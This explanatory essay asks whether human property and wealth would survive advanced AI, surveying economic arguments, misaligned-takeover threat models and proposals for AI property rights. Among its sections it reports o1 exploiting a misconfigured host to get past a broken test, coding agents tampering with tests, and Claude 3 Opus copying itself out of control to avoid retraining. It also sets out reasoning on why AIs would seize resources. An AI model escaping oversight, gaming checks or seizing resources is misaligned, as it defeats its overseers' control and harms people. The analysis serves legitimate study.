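# Whether human property and wealth would survive advanced AI

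## What it means for ownership to survive

Savers, pension funds and foundations that plan to give their money away over decades nearly all assume that they will still own later what they own today. Advanced AI puts that assumption in doubt. Several companies are trying to build AI that can do almost any work a person can do, and some want to go further and build superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Some AI safety researchers expect such a system to take what it wants, regardless of who legally owns it. Some economists and legal scholars think AIs would have their own reasons to honor contracts and respect property. Other researchers think people could lose their wealth, or the power that comes with it, even if every law stays in force and no AI rebels.

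A property right is a claim to use something, sell it or exclude others from it, and it holds only as far as others respect or enforce it. For example, most investors hold a share in a listed company as an entry in a broker's database, which matches an entry in a larger ownership record. The share entitles its owner to part of any dividend, usually a vote, and whatever price a buyer will pay. If the company withholds a dividend it owes her, she can sue, and a judge can order payment. If the company ignores the judge, officials can freeze its bank accounts, backed by the police and, in the last resort, an army. Even then, the dividend is useful to her only if people with something to offer, such as a baker or a landlord, want her money.

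If that line breaks anywhere, she loses the share or the use of it. Forgers with good enough tools could corrupt the records until she could no longer prove the share was hers, even if the courts still worked. Or a court could rule for her and the state could decline to enforce the ruling.

### Four ways to lose

The loss most people think of first is expropriation, in which somebody takes property from its owner without agreed payment, by force or by a change of law. The extreme case would be a takeover in which AI systems seize control that humans cannot win back, but governments can expropriate too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed both kinds of risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out possible nationalisation and "catastrophic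 or existential risks to humanity". Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so including a risk doesn't show how likely it is. Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A policyholder could then have a valid claim that a court would uphold and still collect little, because the insurers could not pay.

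Dilution shrinks an owner's share of total wealth but leaves her title intact. It happens when other people's holdings grow faster than hers or when somebody issues new claims. OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's account of who owns it, gives a small example. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, holds 26% of the stock and a warrant, which is a contractual right to receive more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation gets significant additional stock. Everyone else's percentage then falls, although each of their shares is worth more than ten times as much as before. A diluted owner can be far richer than she was, but she is less able to outbid others for something scarce, such as land in a favoured spot or influence over a government.

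An asset can also lose its value while its owner keeps the title. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, gave several examples in a long letter to his investors dated 24 November 2026, which later leaked. He expects superintelligence in 2028 and thinks most of today's companies will lose their value on the way, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, sets out his reasoning, drawing partly on excerpts published by The Independent. Aschenbrenner expects gold to fall because AI will speed up space technology, allowing miners to reach the asteroids in the early 2030s and make the metal plentiful. He expects real estate to fall because robots will be able to put up buildings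 cheaply anywhere, so buyers will no longer pay extra to be near other buildings and people. He also argues that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" once AI models can improve themselves without human help. He estimates that as much as $500 trillion of wealth is at risk.

These forecasts depend on other forecasts, and the one about gold requires large-scale asteroid mining within a decade. Aschenbrenner's investment record is weak evidence either way. Dina reports that his fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, when bets on AI stocks made with borrowed money went wrong, but was still up 88.5% for the year through September.

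The prediction about buildings has better support, because Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on asteroids or giving a date. They point out that a cheap house plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and that the very rich will not compete to own it. Little of its value comes from the land itself, since the price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rest comes from an ageing structure and, in cities, from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. Land itself might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, so a fall in house values would hurt people who own little else.

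The most pleasant way for owners to lose their advantage is through abundance. If machines make nearly everything so cheaply that people get it free, a fortune can survive intact and buy its owner little that her neighbours don't already have. OpenAI once raised this possibility with its own investors. An earlier version of its page on corporate structure advised them to view money put into its for-profit arm "in the spirit of a donation", since it "may be difficult to know what role money will play" after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. OpenAI was admitting that it didn't know, not predicting that money would cease to matter. The page also warned that the company might never make a profit and that its mission took precedence over any duty to make one. OpenAI had set up the for-profit arm on those terms, with a cap on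 investors' returns and everything above the cap going to the nonprofit.

The notice is no longer on the page. Under the structure OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025, all holders own ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value. This changed the investors' legal position but did not resolve the question about money.

Money would probably still have some use. Even an extremely rich economy has finite energy, land and computing power, and where many parties trade, they need prices to settle who gets what. Two people cannot both have the world's most beautiful beach to themselves. With abundance, people would not need money for food, medicine or a decent home, but they would still bid against each other for whatever stayed scarce.

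### Why capital would matter more if titles hold

If nobody seizes anyone else's property, AI that can replace workers makes owning capital more important than ever. Capital here means productive assets, such as land, factories, chips and company shares, and the money that buys them.

Production has so far needed both capital and labour. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners added machines, each extra machine earned less and each worker became more valuable. Trammell and Patel use this to explain why owners in developed countries have historically received only 20 to 40 percent of national income, while workers received the rest, known as the labour share. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

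A standard textbook formula shows how much turns on that. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, capital's share of income is

s = aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

where a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho) measures how easily capital can stand in for labour. When ρ is below zero, piling up capital lowers the owners' share. When it is above zero, the same piling up pushes their share towards 1. Take a = 0.3, start with K equal to L, and let capital per worker grow a hundredfold. With ρ at −0.5 the owners' share drops from 30% to about 4%. With ρ at 0.5 it climbs to about 81%. (The values are invented. In real history, inventions that let each worker make use of more machines kept the share from collapsing.)

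Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would move the economy from the negative case to the positive one. By full automation they mean that capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Robots that need no human workers stay useful as they multiply, so nearly all income would go to their owners. People might still work, even for high wages, but wages would be a vanishingly small share of total income.

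*Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a 2026 review of the essay, relays two objections to the idea that labour would fade so far. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that limits on energy and computing power would keep AI on the most valuable tasks and leave the others to people, even where people do them worse. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks humans will keep an edge in some jobs, such as podcasting. Smith's argument holds as long as chips and power stay scarce, so it would fail once the "abundant capital" half of the definition came true. Thompson's protects the labour share only if buyers spend a growing part of their budgets on the human version while the machine version gets cheaper. That could happen, but a few jobs like podcasting would not be enough.

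Owners would also gain because they could turn money into results more directly. Today they can easily buy machines, but they have trouble hiring talent. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, but SpaceX still got far ahead. Gifted people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Once AI workers match them, anyone who can afford the chips can run another copy of the best AI worker. People who start with nothing would lose their usual way of building wealth, which is their own work.

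That also makes mistakes permanent. A family that squanders its money today can earn some of it back, but Trammell and Patel think that under full automation neither the spender nor the heirs could ever really recover. Many people would start with nothing. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. Even a broad portfolio of listed shares might not capture the gains, since private firms, which small investors mostly cannot buy into, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. This case is therefore consistent with Aschenbrenner's pessimism about existing companies. Capital as a whole can take almost all income while most of today's shares go to zero, if the income flows to firms that don't exist yet.

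The argument depends on property titles being honored, and Thompson doubts that too. In a passage quoted in *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, he finds it odd that AI with such powers would remain under human control and "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025". Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own AIs. The reviewer's own doubt is political. He thinks voters or revolutionaries would force redistribution well before a few owners held everything. That might rescue the poor, but large owners would still end up with less than they hold title to.

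### Spending now or saving for later

The prospect of huge returns is a reason to save money rather than spend it or give it away today, but the risk of losing the claim to those savings is a reason not to. If the claim survives with probability p, and savings grow by a factor of g when it does, a dollar saved has an expected value of p × g dollars, so saving it is better than using it now only when p × g is greater than 1.

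In a hypothetical case where g = 50 and p = 0.01, a saved dollar is worth 50 cents in expectation, so the owner should use it now. If p is 0.2 instead, the saved dollar is worth ten dollars. The break-even point is p = 0.02. Two people can therefore agree on how fast AI will make the economy grow and still give opposite advice, because one puts the chance that property survives at 1% and the other at 20%.

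The risk of expropriation lowers p, and a collapse in the price of gold or houses lowers g. Dilution changes neither, unless the owner cares about her share relative to other people's. Accounting for abundance requires another factor, v, for how much a future dollar achieves compared with a present one. Saving is then better if p × g × v > 1. In the example with p = 0.2, saving is still better if a future dollar does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. It might do much less if AI has already cured the disease a donor was saving to fight, or more if it buys research that would cost a thousand dollars now.

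The relevant g is growth in the futures where the claim survives. Growth may be fastest where AI is most powerful, and human claims could be least secure in those same futures. Multiplying an average growth forecast by an average chance of survival would then overstate the value of saving.

The rule also treats the fiftieth dollar as worth as much as the first, which suits a large donor better than a household. Suppose instead that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, that she cares equally about now and later, and that she will have no other income later. Suppose also that her savings make her neither better nor worse off if the claim fails. The best fraction of her money to save is then p / (1 + p), which is about 1% when p is 0.01 and about 17% when p is 0.2. This fraction doesn't depend on the growth factor. Faster growth makes each saved dollar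 go further, but it also means she needs the next one less, and under these assumptions the two effects cancel exactly. For her, a higher growth forecast for AI shares is no reason to save more unless it comes with a better chance of keeping them.

The chance that human ownership survives depends on who will be able to honour or ignore human claims. It might be a single dominant AI that no court or army could compel. It might be many AIs with their own goals, which would have to deal with one another as well as with people. Or it might be states and firms that have obedient AIs and no longer need human workers or soldiers.

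## Why a misaligned takeover would void human ownership

If one AI became so powerful that no court or army could compel it, human property would last only as long as the AI chose to respect it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, would have no reason to. He set out much of the argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an answer to technology optimists who say Earth would be safe because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere. The essay is about sunlight, but the same reasoning covers anything humans own that an AI could use. It depends on four premises:

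1. The AI is indifferent to humans. It neither likes nor hates them.
2. More resources always help with at least some of its goals.
3. It can take what humans hold at little cost to itself.
4. Humans can sell it nothing worth as much as the resources they use up.

If all four are true, letting people keep their property makes the AI worse off, so it has no reason to honour their titles. *Dos Capital* (2026), a response to Trammell and Patel's essay, quotes Yudkowsky comparing reliance on legal ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

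### The price of a little sunlight

An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap for the light to get through. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts a fraction

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

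of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky applies that fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, and gets about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't.

Some readers objected that Arnault gives to charity, and one put the total at around $100 million. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault does good, but argues that you can infer very little from his wealth about whether he will pay for any particular thing, because that depends on whether he wants it. At $77 each, Arnault could pay for about 2.2 billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

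The Arnault comparison is a good answer to people who think an AI would be sure to be generous if it had to give up very little. It doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to humans, which the argument has to establish separately. As another reader pointed out, the comparison is also slightly inexact, because people would be asking the AI to let them keep what they already have, while a stranger who writes to Arnault is asking for something new. That difference wouldn't make an indifferent AI any more sympathetic. But Arnault keeps his $77 by doing nothing, whereas the AI would have to act to get Earth's sunlight, and people would resist.

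Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky's argument, thinks trade would usually take fewer resources for an AI than war. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that leaving people alone would be risky. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, so an AI would want to stop them even if it had no use for their land. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the essay replied that a very advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. That would save lives but not much wealth, because a cautious AI would first confiscate the chips, data centres, laboratories and power stations people would need to build a rival. These would also be the most valuable assets in an automated economy.

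### What comparative advantage leaves out

Some optimists think humans could pay for their sunlight. They appeal to comparative advantage, the result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more cheaply. Yudkowsky accepts the result and illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | 10 hotdogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
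| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for the hotdogs and 8 for the buns), and Sylvania needs 50 (30 for the hotdogs and 20 for the buns). With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and both countries get what they wanted with less work.

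This works because Freedonia can make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania can make only 1.5. At a price of two buns per hotdog, both countries gain from trading, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

The theorem compares trading with being left alone, not with conquest. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour out of 26. Suppose, using invented figures, that Sylvania's fields would save it three hours and that seizing them would take one. Freedonia would then need 24 hours if it took the fields, compared with 25 if it traded. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas, who could have gained by trading with the people living there but could often gain more by taking their land.

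The theorem also assumes that both parties continue to exist. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theorem shows who should do which task, but not whether the pay will cover food. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work no longer covered their upkeep. If a truck can do a horse's daily work for $5, nobody will pay more than $5 for the horse's work, and if its feed and pasture cost $8 a day, its owner loses at least $3 a day by keeping it. Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically, and that the remaining horses are here because some people enjoy having them.

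Humans also need land and energy to stay alive. If an AI could get more out of a wheat field by covering it with solar panels, people with only their labour to sell could not outbid it for the field. The field's owner would be better off, since she could refuse to sell, or sell and live on the proceeds. Horses never had that choice, and the pseudonymous blogger Sherrinford argues in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) that the theorem of comparative advantage never applied to them, because it assumes that each party owns itself and can walk away from a bad deal.

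People who own things are therefore in a much stronger position than horses, provided others respect their ownership. But comparative advantage can't be used to show that ownership would survive, because the theorem assumes that ownership is respected. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection against it, but that the prospect of trade gives no extra security to people who don't.

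For a while, an AI would need human labor to run power stations and chip factories, so it would hurt itself by taking people's property. That protection would last until machines could do the work, which Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to arrange quickly.

### Would it always want more?

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would leave humans nearly everything, but Yudkowsky thinks AI companies would go on to build more ambitious ones. He writes that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

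He also makes the more technical argument that if training produces an AI with a hundred different goals, only one has to be open-ended for the AI to gain from every extra bit of energy. Even an AI with modest goals might build a more ambitious successor, because delegating the work could be the easiest way to do it.

His main example was o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In a security exercise, OpenAI had asked it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left open a control system on the machine hosting the test. It used that system to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

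Some more recent coding agents have also cheated at ordinary programming tasks by tampering with the tests their code was supposed to pass instead of fixing the code.

Such cases are good evidence that training agents to finish hard tasks can also teach them to get around obstacles, including ones people put there on purpose. They are much weaker evidence that this training gives agents unlimited goals. The o1 model acted as if it wanted the hidden text, and it had no further use for the machine once it had the text. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a job might still stop when the job is done. This is less reassuring if companies start giving agents jobs such as curing ageing, where there is almost always something more to try.

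### Could a little caring be enough?

An AI might spare humans even if it cared about them only very slightly, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made this case in a reply to Soares's essay. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and thinks nobody understands AI psychology well enough to rule them all out.

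He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, mostly because AIs might fight one another for control or be too weak to take over without killing people. He was objecting to estimates closer to 99%.

Yudkowsky argues that making an AI care about humans a little is about as hard as making it care completely. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he compares it to writing an operating system that is Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

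He and Soares develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still edit them, just as people who love nature might remove its parasites if they could. Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could go wrong in many ways. It might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them.

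The Windows comparison is less convincing because engineers don't have to write an AI's concern for people from nothing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's models begin by learning from human writing, which plausibly gives them fairly human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty. An AI can understand a concept without caring about it, but this training still makes total indifference harder to assume, and Christiano seems right that the confident predictions of death go beyond the evidence.

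For someone with savings, though, his reply is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the AI devotes a trillionth of the Sun's output to humans. That is about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is too little to leave the planet as it is, but nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky calculates human bodies run on, at 100 watts each. An AI that cared only that much could keep everyone alive in artificial habitats and take the whole Earth for itself.

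A misaligned AI that took over would have no particular reason to divide what it gave humans according to who owned what before. It might let people keep their homes because they are attached to them. It would be much less likely to let someone keep a thousand data centres that it wanted to use.

### When the AI obeys someone, or tries to do good

Even an aligned AI could ignore property rights. *On owning galaxies* (2026) disputes the idea that AI shares will one day be worth moons or galaxies, using the example of a chief executive who has a superintelligence that does whatever he tells it. If his board votes to remove him, he has a legal duty to go, but nobody can make him. Shareholders have rights against him only while somebody more powerful will enforce them.

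A superintelligence that wanted the best for humanity might not protect existing wealth either. The essay argues that it would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution that existed when it took control. If it gave everyone an equal share, most people would gain, but a billionaire or a large foundation would lose nearly everything. A claim's chance of surviving may therefore depend on its size.

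Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a comment on the essay that property could survive. He agreed that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". But he thinks a well-behaved AI would probably follow its specification, its maker's document on how it should act. He expects specifications to keep requiring AIs to serve their users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. A chief executive who wanted to add a line giving himself supreme power would have to get it past his safety staff, his shareholders and the government, or hide it from them. Money could then stay valuable, partly because rich people would be in charge of the transition and partly because nobody would have time to replace the existing order.

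Other commenters doubted this would hold. One noted that current models cheat at programming tasks, which their specifications don't allow. Another thought a company could publish one specification and secretly train its AI on something else. A third said most shareholders would have no direct influence over an AI's values during the critical period, so any rights they kept would depend on the executives who did have that influence. Even a commenter who thought a board might divide control of a superintelligence according to shareholdings put the chance at only 1–2%.

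Alexander's route is more believable than most because it does not require anyone to be especially generous. But it works only if the training succeeds and the people who can change the specification do not change it. In the ending of *AI 2027* that he cites, investors become enormously rich and still rank below the tiny group that controls the AIs.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share the wealth once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. It considers one future in which AIs own capital alongside humans and respect human ownership, and another in which humans and AIs come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AIs seize all physical capital. The AIs would then set human incomes, "potentially at zero". The rest of the paper assumes that humanity avoids this second outcome.

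That is a reasonable assumption for a paper about tax policy, since no tax can bind an AI that ignores the law, but it limits what the paper's proposals can achieve. One of its most favoured policies, universal basic capital, would give every citizen a right to part of the income from capital. This would help people who own nothing and can no longer earn a living. But it relies on new property rights, and an AI that disregarded existing ones would have no more reason to respect these.

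## Why AIs might keep to law and trade

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people worry too much about what future robots will value and too little about whether they will obey the law. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would want a place where their skills sold well, goods were cheap and nobody robbed them, and few would choose by how its people answer surveys about values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, he thought, the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire to. Humans will have few skills to offer, so they should mostly care whether the robots respect their property. In a rich enough world, even a modest retirement income would buy a comfortable life.

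*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI that wanted us to be happy would in principle be far better for us than one that only traded with us. That's true, but it doesn't help if nobody knows how to build an AI that wants us to be happy. The bigger problem is that Hanson's prediction that humans would prosper depends on robots keeping the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves. Many AIs with different goals would probably want some rules for dealing with one another, but it isn't obvious why those rules would cover us.

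### What a war would cost

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight, Matthew Barnett argued that AIs would keep to law and trade. The essay compares sparing Earth's sunlight to a billionaire giving someone $77. Barnett pointed out that workers earn far more than that from billionaires, and that some countries with almost no army still don't get invaded. He attributes this to self-interest rather than generosity, because even a much stronger side usually loses more by fighting than by compromising.

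*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects 0.5 × 80% = 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

If the odds were less even, peace might leave humans with very little. If the AIs had a 99% chance of winning, they would expect 79.2% from a war and humans would expect 0.8%. Both sides would then do better under a settlement that gave humans 1% than by fighting. Barnett thinks humans can probably keep a significant amount of property, but he doesn't claim that they will always own most of the wealth or stay in control.

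He expects AIs to emerge within existing law. Unlike animals, they will be able to talk to us and make contracts, so they can get rich without overthrowing the legal system. He expects AIs to eventually take over from human police in enforcing the law on other AIs, but thinks their legal system would descend from ours and inherit many of its features.

Another commenter thought this would leave superintelligent AIs producing everything while humans lived off investments and taxes. The commenter thought the AIs could easily solve this problem by coordinating on a new system in which humans got nothing.

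Barnett replied that the AIs would first have to agree on whom to rob. Smarter models cost more to run, so companies will build many AIs that are only as intelligent as their jobs require. Some might be no smarter than people, and some people might upgrade themselves, so "humans" wouldn't be an obvious group to single out. AIs might as easily divide the world into workers and property owners. Robbing any group would also set a precedent that others could later use against the robbers.

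This is more reassuring for humans in general than for humans with savings, because if AIs did divide the world into workers and owners, people who live off their investments would count as owners.

The commenter also found the argument about precedent unpersuasive, because large groups of AIs might share the same goals and act together. Once technology stopped advancing, they might also be able to foresee every remaining shift in power and confirm that robbing humans would never harm them later. Barnett doubted that quadrillions of AIs could act together so easily.

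Nobody has observed a society with advanced AI, so whether human property would survive in one depends heavily on what AIs would lose by robbing us. Salib and Goldstein think the AIs would lose a trading partner, while Guive Assadi thinks the AIs would lose confidence in one another.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Under current law an AI is its owner's property. If its goals don't suit the company that made it, the company can delete or retrain it with the state's backing. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that this gives a misaligned AI a reason to strike first. Their argument is about AIs of roughly human ability, which would be strong enough to threaten us but not sure of winning.

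There is some evidence that AIs can resist retraining. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) cites a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, a model now several generations old. In one setting, when the model had information about new training that conflicted with its values, it took an opportunity to copy itself out of the company's control 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% without that information. The researchers supplied the opportunity, so the result shows that a model can act on a motive to resist retraining, but not that it could escape.

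Salib and Goldstein give each outcome a number of points:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

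A law against deleting AIs might not be enough to change this. Companies could still make AIs work for them, but they would have to treat the AIs well enough that obeying was worth more to them than the 1,000 points they expect from war. If exploiting AIs brings in 5,000 points, humans can give up 1,500 and still have more than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. But if it brings in only 3,999, giving up more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AIs alone, and then the AIs would attack.

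Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small deals like this one, but they could not enforce a treaty against all-out war, because there might be no courts left afterwards. In their model, each deal is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001 points, more than it could have got by attacking.

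That break-even point is less secure than it looks. An AI that attacks later would presumably keep what it had already earned, so what matters is how much trade is still to come. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means giving future gains less weight than present ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but with their numbers that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal counts for δ (delta) times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth

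3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The formula also works if δ is the chance, after each deal, that AIs will still have any use for humans. If they put that chance at 99.9%, they would expect 3,000 points from trade and would do better by attacking. The points are invented, so 0.9994 isn't a forecast, and bigger deals would lower it, but the example shows that trading indefinitely isn't always worth more than stealing once.

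Trust also matters, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking first than by waiting, even when trade is worth more than war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting AIs the rights would itself show them that humans meant to cooperate.

Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein, like Noah Smith, think an AI short of computer chips might leave some work to people, such as maintaining its servers, since humans don't need chips to live. But an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They say their scheme would stop protecting people once human labour became worthless. Humans could still sell land and other resources, but each only once.

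The model treats humanity as a single player, which gives investors a further reason to worry. Real AIs could keep hiring electricians while confiscating the shares of people who had never done anything for the AIs, and the electricians might not strike in response.

### Property as a convention among AIs

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, also wants AIs to have economic rights, but his argument doesn't depend on AIs buying anything from humans. Humans could be "pure rentiers", living entirely off what they own. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so he has a professional interest in AI development going ahead.

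Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal hands is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being robbed next. People who expect to be robbed stop working and investing, so even the robbers would find less to buy. He expects AIs that own property to reason the same way about robbing humans.

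Assadi's evidence comes from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned food between 1918 and 1921. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain all of the decline. And the Bolsheviks took property from people who ran farms and factories, while the humans in Assadi's scenario wouldn't be running anything.

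Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that property rights are useful because they encourage those who can do useful work to do it, so AIs could rob the idle and leave the productive alone. Assadi asked him to imagine three kinds of AI of increasing ability. The weakest have jobs now, but better models will one day make them obsolete. They will then be living off their savings, like the humans, so they wouldn't want a rule that the useless can be robbed.

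The strongest AIs might never have to fear having their property seized, but they might depend on weaker AIs for some work. The weaker AIs could strike or demand higher wages. If the strong AIs tried to seize their property, the weaker ones might wreck their own computers first.

This answer gives working AIs a selfish reason to defend idle owners, which makes it better than it first appears. But it still depends on weaker AIs thinking of themselves as future retirees like us rather than as AIs.

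Under Assadi's plan, human owners could keep land, chips and companies, but they could no longer own AIs, a change he compares to the end of slavery. As a compromise, he suggests that developers could keep a share of their AIs' earnings. He expects AIs to end up with most property in any case, because they will earn more than people and invest what they earn.

The comparison with slavery also counts against him. Abolition cancelled a whole class of property, but people who owned houses and farms didn't stop investing for fear that theirs would be next. Societies can sometimes draw a sharp line between what they will take and what they won't, and AIs might likewise take human property while respecting each other's.

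### Would AI law cover humans?

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would find it easy to respect each other's property while ignoring ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they compare this to the way you don't conclude a farmer is a thief when you see him take eggs from his hen.

They also think AIs might not need to judge each other by past behaviour. One AI might be able to inspect another's mind to check whether it plans to steal. Or two AIs could jointly build a third that both trusted to look after their interests. People couldn't join in, because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from one built to cheat them.

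They then imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and requires people to obey decisions the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. It would be safe to predict that the mice wouldn't stay in charge, though hard to predict when the people would take over or what government they would set up.

Assadi thinks comparisons with animals are misleading. He argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't make them understand an offer, whereas AIs will be able to make us understand theirs. He also notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though the man doesn't understand its legal structure or software. Assadi doubts that AIs will solve their problems with each other by reading each other's minds, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and either party could hide a back door in an AI that they built together.

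The ice-cream seller is a good counterexample to the claim that a large gap in ability is enough to make property unsafe. But a state much stronger than Amazon protects him, and the example doesn't explain why a state run by AIs would protect people.

Filan objected that if fear of setting a bad example protected the weak, people who worry about AI should have stopped eating pigs, and most haven't. Assadi agreed, but replied that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that better ones are coming. Animals also don't respect anyone else's rights, so we break no mutual arrangement by eating them.

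Assadi takes Tasmania more seriously. Rising seas had isolated the island thousands of years before British settlers arrived around 1800. The settlers killed many of the islanders and took the land, and most of the survivors died after the authorities moved them to a penal colony. A small population descends from the islanders today. Assadi calls this the most plausible case he knows of where taking everything clearly served the takers' interests. But the technological gap was enormous from the start, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Filan said the gap between AIs and humans would presumably become that large one day. Assadi replied that by then they would have shared a system of property for a long time.

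The Cherokees' history suggests that this may not be enough. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, but President Andrew Jackson's government took their land. Assadi argues that the seizure was irrational as well as unjust, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars worse. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy made economic sense, though he doesn't call it just. Under that policy, tribes would learn to farm more intensively, keep perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest in half-forced sales.

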